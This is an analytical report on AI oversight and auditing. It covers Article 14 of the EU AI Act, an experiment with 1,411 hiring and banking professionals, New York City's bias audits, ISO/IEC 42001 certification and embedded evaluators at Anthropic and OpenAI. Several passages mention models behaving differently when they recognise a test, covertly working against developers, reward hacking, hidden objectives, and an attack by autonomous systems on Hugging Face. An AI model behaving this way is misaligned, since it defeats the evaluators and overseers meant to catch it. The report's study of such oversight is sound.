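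In July 2026 the EU approved the Digital Omnibus for AI, an amendment that postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), one reason was to make sure that companies had the standards before the duties began. This suggests that the law depends considerably on those standards.

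In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor has published its own non-binding guide to Article 14. AESIA (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether overseers notice. In its example, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. This mode would test what the right-hand column of the table describes.

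The guide then lists 32 documents and manuals that companies can prepare. For the forced-error mode, it lists a set of manuals describing the function but no report of the test results, although that would also be documentation. A company could therefore have a complete file even if doctors missed every planted error.

This is good evidence that assessors favour checkable controls. The law requires effective oversight, but the evidence companies are learning to collect mostly shows that they have arranged for oversight, not that it is effective. The new testing clause is a reason not to overstate this claim.

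### What a checklist costs, and what an experiment costs

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) set out the choice between the two kinds of evidence. At one end is a checklist that an auditor could take almost directly from Article 14, covering whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. At the other end are studies in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct the decision accurately.

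The checklist is quick, and a small firm can afford it. But an assessor may assume that oversight works because the items are in place. It is also hard to know where the list should stop, since it could cover the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and much else. Experiments give direct evidence, but they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A software update or a change of staff might alter how people respond to the system.

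Measuring how reliably a recruiter catches errors takes many applications. If a recruiter catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the score is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the range to between 74% and 85%. Planted errors also need to be rare, because a recruiter who sees one in every third application will soon be looking for them. At one error in 50 applications, 200 errors require 10,000 applications.

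Even then, the recruiter may know that a test is under way. AESIA confines forced errors to test environments because an error planted in live use could cause a real one. A doctor who has been told to expect wrong doses may read more carefully than usual. Evaluation awareness is therefore a problem for tests of overseers as well as models, so an assessor who studies the human instead of the model still faces it.

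Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That seems to be the wrong trigger, because a well-organised company with inattentive overseers would produce very clear checklist results. It would make more sense to test the systems where a missed error could do the most harm, plus a few chosen at random.

They argue more persuasively that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can pass as compliant, because a company can explain afterwards why it was the best one available. Small businesses, meanwhile, cannot tell whether they comply and may hesitate to use AI at all.

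Cost may also help explain why assessors prefer what they can check. Laux and Ruschemeier think the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight scheme empirically for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so expensive everywhere. If they are right, regulators demand what is easy to check because it costs less, and an official who fully understood what a checklist misses might make the same choice.

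### The duty to be "aware"

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Researchers documented it in aviation long before the current wave of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of this bias.

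The easiest way for providers to comply is to tell overseers about automation bias in a sentence in the manual or a pop-up on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as requiring no more than this. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make it effective. They also acknowledge that the wording may be weak because psychologists are still uncertain about what causes automation bias in these settings and how to reduce it.

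The Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of the provider, the software company, which controls little beyond the interface and the instructions. Tiredness, workload, task complexity and whether people have to answer for their decisions also affect the bias, and the employer, as deployer, controls most of these. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) should oblige deployers to deal with the bias too, because "necessary" training and support ought to include whatever Article 14 treats as important. They call this reading plausible, but a court might disagree.

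Proving a breach would be difficult. A recruiter who accepts one bad recommendation may have been careless, or may have agreed with it for good reasons. Showing bias requires evidence from many decisions, and re-creating the workplace as an experiment after the fact would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the training materials and the logs. If a recruiter approved 300 rankings at four seconds each, the timestamps would be good evidence of how much attention they got. In this case a checkable control would help with the study of dispositions, which such controls are said to crowd out.

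Experts would also need to know the right decision, and often nobody does. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a provider promises that its hiring system will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is therefore 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. EU discrimination law also does not require the overseer to apply the provider's 80% threshold.

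Pressing overseers to resist the system can also lead them to reject good advice, and the applicants they then treat wrongly have rights too. Article 14 does not mention "algorithm aversion", psychologists' term for the reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has run a large experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes, and also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

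The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It came to favour men strongly and Germans less so. A "fair" AI did not receive gender or nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, again from Italy and Germany, chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone (460 people), with the fair AI (474) or the generic AI (477). The human resources professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

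The professionals hardly followed either AI. Even when it recommended one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when ignoring the advice altogether would have given about 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Nor did having an AI improve their choices:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
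| Bankers: amount repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| If they had always followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Human resources: sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If they had always followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Working alone, both groups did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random. The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers did not test it on a separate group of applicants.

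The advice was weak, but it affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men. The fair AI removed this preference. The generic AI also reduced the disadvantage for men, and among male professionals it produced a bias against women. The report's executive summary and the conference paper, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe this reversal as a general result, but the report's detailed results show it clearly only among male professionals.

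German professionals working alone favoured German applicants, while Italians showed no preference by nationality. The generic AI made both groups less likely to choose Italian applicants, and the change was larger among the Italians. The fair AI did not reduce the Germans' bias, and people's own preferences affected their choices with either AI.

Shorter accounts of the study can mislead. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, reported in an early summary that overseers "largely ignored" the advice. In an announcement a year later, it stressed that they were just as likely to follow either AI, which a reader could easily take to mean that they followed both. The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. The Act warns overseers only about automation bias.

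The set-up included a fair part of what an assessor would check for under Article 14(4). The researchers told the professionals what the AI took into account, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each recommendation came with a grade for every characteristic, and everyone was free to choose the other applicant. Despite these measures, the generic AI still turned choices against Italians.

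Asking the overseers would not have revealed the problem. Users of the generic AI rated it as no less fair than users of the fair AI rated theirs, although the researchers had told participants which one they were using. People who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A questionnaire would therefore measure very little of a person's automation bias.

The experiment is limited as evidence about Article 14. Nobody told the professionals that their job was to prevent discrimination, and their pay depended on picking good performers. They had no training as overseers, received no feedback, and made a dozen choices for an average of about €5. In interviews with 13 of them, participants mostly put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Trained overseers with that guidance might do better.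 The results show what happens when an organisation assigns oversight to an ordinary decision-maker without this preparation, which is probably how many will comply.

The results also bear on whether neglecting a system's own tendencies matters for safety. The two AIs had different tendencies, and some of that difference remained after human review. A provider that had only arranged for good oversight would have left more discrimination against Italians than one that had changed the system. But the researchers made the fairer AI by leaving out two inputs, which an assessor could confirm from the code, although income and education may still carry some of the same information. In a simple system like this one, then, a tendency can be checkable too.

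### The "false sense of security"

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more broadly against relying on overseers. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them, including the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restrict fully automated decisions. Others require a human to make the final decision or to review it in a "meaningful" way.

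Green finds that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. As a result, the policies give governments a "false sense of security" in adopting algorithms they ought to reject, and let agencies and vendors blame a junior official when something goes wrong. The incorrect entry about fire suppression in the Nimrod's safety case gave similar false reassurance.

The evidence is stronger for the first flaw than for the second. Many experiments support the first, and the Joint Research Centre's results fit it. The second is a claim about what officials would have done without the oversight rule, which a survey of policy documents cannot show. Without the rule, some governments might have bought the same algorithm and used it with no human involved.

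The AI Act contains a provision of the kind that worries Green, under which the presence of a human removes other checks. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in high-risk fields from the high-risk rules, including one that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely on the system anyway, and that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will then not apply.

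European judges have been less willing to treat the presence of a human as sufficient. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender's decision depends decisively on it, even when an employee formally makes that decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the court's interpretation of the GDPR. The court's question, how much the score influenced the outcome, belongs in the right-hand column of the table.

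Green would keep humans involved, but would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes a narrower change to the AI Act, adding randomised trials of oversight to the assessment that high-risk systems already undergo. If a system proved to have biases that overseers could not prevent, the company would not be allowed to deploy it in that form.

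Human overseers would sometimes pass such trials. The same article mentions drivers who took over in time when an automated car got into danger, child-welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and the millions of people who have spotted chatbots' factual errors. In these cases, the person could often see the mistake or knew something the system did not. By contrast, the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the same six facts as the generic AI and never learned how their choices turned out. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise attributes many failures of oversight to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. This suggests that oversight can work, and that an assessor needs to find out where it does.

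### Whether Article 14 takes effort from elsewhere

Article 14 offers less evidence about crowding out than about the other claims, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Companies have been preparing for them, but nobody can yet compare their work before and after the duties take effect.

The Digital Omnibus may unintentionally allow researchers to compare two groups of providers. From December 2027 to August 2028, providers of standalone high-risk systems will have to comply, while providers of AI embedded in products will not yet have to. A researcher could track what each group spends on documenting oversight, testing overseers and studying how its systems behave. The comparison would be imperfect because makers of medical devices and machinery already work under other safety laws, and many will prepare well before their deadline.

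In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, what gets crowded out depends on which tasks compete for the same people's effort. The same compliance team would often both document an override and run trials of it, so pressure to produce documents could easily reduce the number of trials. Research into a model's dispositions takes different skills, and at a large developer different people do it. Article 14 is therefore more likely to crowd out good tests of human oversight than the study of model dispositions.

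Some of the required paperwork may help the study of model dispositions. AESIA recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally decided. Over a year, a hiring system would produce thousands of these pairs. An employer could use them to find recruiters who never disagree with the ranking, and a provider could find the kinds of applicant for whom recruiters' decisions most often differ from the system's proposals.

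## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires some employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats applicants. The law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July. Unlike a rule about stop buttons, it requires a measurement of what the software does, so it offers a chance to see how much regulators learn from measuring a system's behaviour.

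### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It applies only if the employer relies heavily on the result, which the city's final rule defines as relying on it alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer who bases 51% of the decision on the score and 49% on an interview has to comply, but one who weights them equally generally does not.

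An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but does not need the city's approval. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them which qualifications the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation.

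### The impact ratio

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's impact ratio for such a system is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

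Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 must publish that figure and may then keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action in response to the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The final rule illustrates the calculation with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and the example includes no further step for the employer.

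### What the number leaves out

The law does not require auditors to test for bias by age or disability. It takes its categories from a form on which employers already report the sex and race of their staff to the federal government, which suggests that lawmakers chose them partly because they were easy to count. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that industry lobbying also helped keep the list short.

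The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose a tool selects everyone who holds a certain certificate. At one firm, 40% of the men and 30% of the women who apply have it, so the ratio is 0.75. At another, 35% of each do, so the ratio is 1, although the tool follows the same rule. The ratio therefore has weak construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure) as a measure of the tool's disposition. An employer can even rely on an audit that pools its data with other companies', including data from different kinds of job.

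For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. Employers seldom use the median as their cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, 16 men and four women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 4/16 = 0.25. The audit also does not cover what people do with the tool's advice, which the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly ignored.

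Many applicants, moreover, do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between:

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Another hypothetical audit in the city's rule shows how wide this range can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.84. The tool also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

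Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they applied it to real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in ratios that employers publish to two decimal places.

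### Employers who posted nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. A year later, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the total at only about 25 companies.

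These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, and others may have decided that they did not rely on theirs heavily enough for the law to apply. Of 26 employers who replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can check whether an employer has posted an audit but cannot see how much weight the employer gives a score, and so cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

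Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The researchers suspect that employers were withholding bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell short of the four-fifths rule. An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing a ratio of 0.6, because it could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

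### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 posted by 31 organisations. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%, so this result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

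Some of the audits could not have detected bias. If an employer has too little data from real use, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standards for it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Auditors and vendors nonetheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor awarded passes even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A reader who trusted these verdicts would have less reason to investigate further.

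### An easy check that the city missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, judged this enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, though these were not proven violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

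The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

In June 2025, before these findings came out, the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga 2025). She said it took an "education-first" approach and had not received many complaints. The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. If an employer gives no notice, applicants may never learn that software rejected them, and those who did suspect it and called 311 might not have got through.

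The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection takes complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. It passes claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, so it could not have done much with a complaint about bias itself.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could reveal how an employer uses a score, which no posted summary shows. The city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under its *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

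The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. In an autumn 2026 speech, reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Algorithmic decisions are among the department's priorities, but so are personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so investigators will have to divide their time between these and hiring software.

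### A narrow measure and weak enforcement

The law had two separate faults, a poor measure and weak enforcement. Full enforcement would have made employers publish more impact ratios, but with the same gaps on age and disability and the same unrealistic use of the median. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to breaches of the rules. An inspector might have had to accept even the randomly generated scores, provided the summary explained where they came from. A far better measure would also have achieved little while employers could safely ignore it. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

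The faults also need different fixes. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place. This would make missing and defective audits easier to spot, but it would not make the ratio more informative. For that, they propose testing for bias against more groups and at every score level. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by a tool's purpose, so that employers could no longer avoid the law by describing their decisions differently.

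New York lawmakers chose a duty that was fairly easy to check, but the city hardly checked it. The streetlight criticism usually assumes that the easy checks are at least carried out. A preference for easy evidence may explain why lawmakers chose this measure, but it cannot explain why the department overlooked problems in documents that were already public. A lack of staff and expertise is a better explanation.

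The case offers little support for crowding out. The department said it had no expertise in AI before the law, so it had no deeper study of hiring software to give up. Companies might have been doing such study, but neither group of researchers measured what employers or vendors stopped doing after the law.

### Something to contest

A narrow published number can still be useful to people outside the company. Wright and colleagues criticize the law harshly, but they think it has made some early progress by getting employers to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This may or may not have helped applicants, since employers don't have to publish impact ratios for the human recruiters who replace the tools.

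Publication also lets outsiders challenge a company's claims, though the law makes this harder than it should be. The Cornell students often failed to find anything in half an hour. Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours, and found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. But the Comptroller's staff could compare the department's verdicts with the documents only because employers had posted them. And because the rule requires employers to explain where their test data came from, researchers discovered that an auditor had tested a hiring tool on random numbers.

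## What AI auditors certify: management systems, frontier audits and embedded evaluators

An auditor can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI certification standard, without measuring a model's behaviour, whereas New York City's auditors at least had to measure what a hiring tool did. The international bodies ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its work on AI. Companies pay an outside certification body to check that their system meets the standard.

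### What the certificate covers

A company first chooses the scope of its certificate, which may be the whole business or a single product. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then reviews the 38 controls in an annex to the standard. These include controls on event logs, data quality, supplier relationships and how staff can report concerns. In a statement of applicability, the company lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

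The audit has two stages. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people work the way the documents describe. If the auditors find a serious gap, the company must address it before receiving the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit to re-examine part of the system.

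One of the controls covers verification and validation, which means checking that an AI system does what it should. The company must define and document how it tests the system and set criteria for using those tests. The online shop could satisfy this with a test plan for its refund agent, a pass mark (say, the correct return deadline in 490 of 500 trial conversations), dated results and the name of the manager who approved the release. The auditor might ask an engineer to show the results for the latest version and explain what happened the last time a version failed, but would not normally question the agent itself.

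This kind of audit would be more likely to expose a shop that never ran its tests than one that tested for the wrong thing. If the shop's own risk assessment listed misleading answers as a danger, a good auditor would ask why the shop hadn't tested for them, but the auditor could easily miss a danger the shop had never thought of.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. A customer can infer that an accredited outside body examined how Anthropic manages AI risks and found that its management system met the standard, but not how often Claude gives false answers or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Because the certificate applies to the management system, it stays valid when the company replaces one model with another. These limits aren't defects, since the certificate doesn't cover any model's character,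 but a buyer would be wrong to read it as a safety rating.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and reporting serious incidents. prEN 18286 is the European standard for that duty. The European standards bodies approved it in 2026, but providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the law only once the Official Journal cites it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption. The European standard must also serve the Act's aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies more freedom to set their own objectives.

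### Why an auditor would start with records

Management controls make later tests repeatable and attributable, which gives auditors a good reply to the complaint that all this is paperwork. Suppose a researcher finds that the refund agent misled 12 of 400 customers in March. If the shop kept no record of which model and instructions the agent was using, nobody can repeat the test, tell whether an April update fixed the problem, or find out who approved the March version. A study of the agent's disposition needs version records, logs and named owners as much as a compliance audit does. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point about outside evaluators, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

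The reply depends on somebody doing the later test. A company that keeps version records but never studies its model's behaviour still doesn't know how the model behaves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, worry that even the much deeper audits they propose could become a "checkbox exercise", and they list high quality standards first among the challenges.

### Audits of frontier developers

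The proposal for frontier audits covers companies whose AI is at most about a year behind the best available. Outside experts would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several people who wrote the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now do such work, so they have an interest in the demand for it.

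Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects, such as users becoming addicted to AI or getting its help to harm themselves. A model's dispositions matter mainly for unintended behaviour, which includes harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal. They also matter for the social effects, which depend partly on how a model tends to respond to a lonely or desperate person. Information security depends almost entirely on what the company does.

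Company practices matter for the other risks too. A developer may run a model internally for months before releasing it, and a model that does well in tests could still cause harm during that time if nobody monitors it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at computing hardware, governance and internal use as well as the model. They call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole.

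To show how much confidence an audit deserves, they define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | How far the auditors can go | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They depend heavily on what the company provides and speak mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
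| AAL-3 | They take less on trust and examine a fuller range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out that the company deceived them on anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Unlike a three-year certificate, the audit's conclusions would come with conditions and would lapse automatically if, for example, the company changed the model in a way that undermined them.

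The top level removes doubt about whether the company is lying, but the company may not know what its model would do in an untested situation. In that case, an auditor who had seen everything the company has would still face the inference problem that Santos-Grueiro describes, although access to the model's internals might help. Experiments in which auditors look for hidden objectives can test how much it helps.

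Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra adds that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If that is right, auditors may stick to access rules and documents because they have methods for checking those.

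### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers of an evaluation also need to know what the evaluators could see and who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. It scores each report on nine points, giving each point a score from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The scores measure how fully a report describes the evaluation, so a thorough description of a badly designed test could earn a 2.

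The reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30 on average) and what was evaluated (1.25). They scored far lower on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and lowest on what Staufer and colleagues call integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about integrity. No report scored a 2 on either.

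These omissions matter a great deal for claims about dispositions. A finding of no deception is stronger evidence from a team that spent three months with the training records than from one that had a week with the public version. As with the Nimrod's missing fire suppression system, a preference for checkable evidence can't explain why reports left this information out, because access and payment are easy to state and fairly easy to verify. Staufer and colleagues suggest another reason, that developers have an interest in favourable results. They propose a standard form, the "audit card", on which evaluators would report such details and justify their choices.

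### METR's staff at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. In September 2026, after news of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

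Anthropic was the first to give such access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving it to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions, and it provides the team's equipment and workspace.

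METR's first results came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since 12 August. In eleven weeks they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

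Most readers have to take that conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they could not tell from most of the reports in the Audit Cards study. But METR's deep access has not given the public much more to check, and outsiders have to trust its judgement much as a customer trusts the body that issued Anthropic's certificate.

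On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence of independence, and it shows what a deeper audit can add to a certificate. Auditors of a management system can confirm that a company has a threshold and a procedure for applying it, but METR asked whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

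Both documents are mainly about how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how well the company judged the consequences, rather than what Claude tends to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot that came closer to studying dispositions, though METR had less access. The pilot assessed the risk of misaligned behaviour by AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

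### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme is aimed more directly at model behaviour. On 16 November 2026 the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo Research published about the terms, and Transluce set out its own in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

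| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access |
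| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training) | Six weeks from early December, with a public report on released models |
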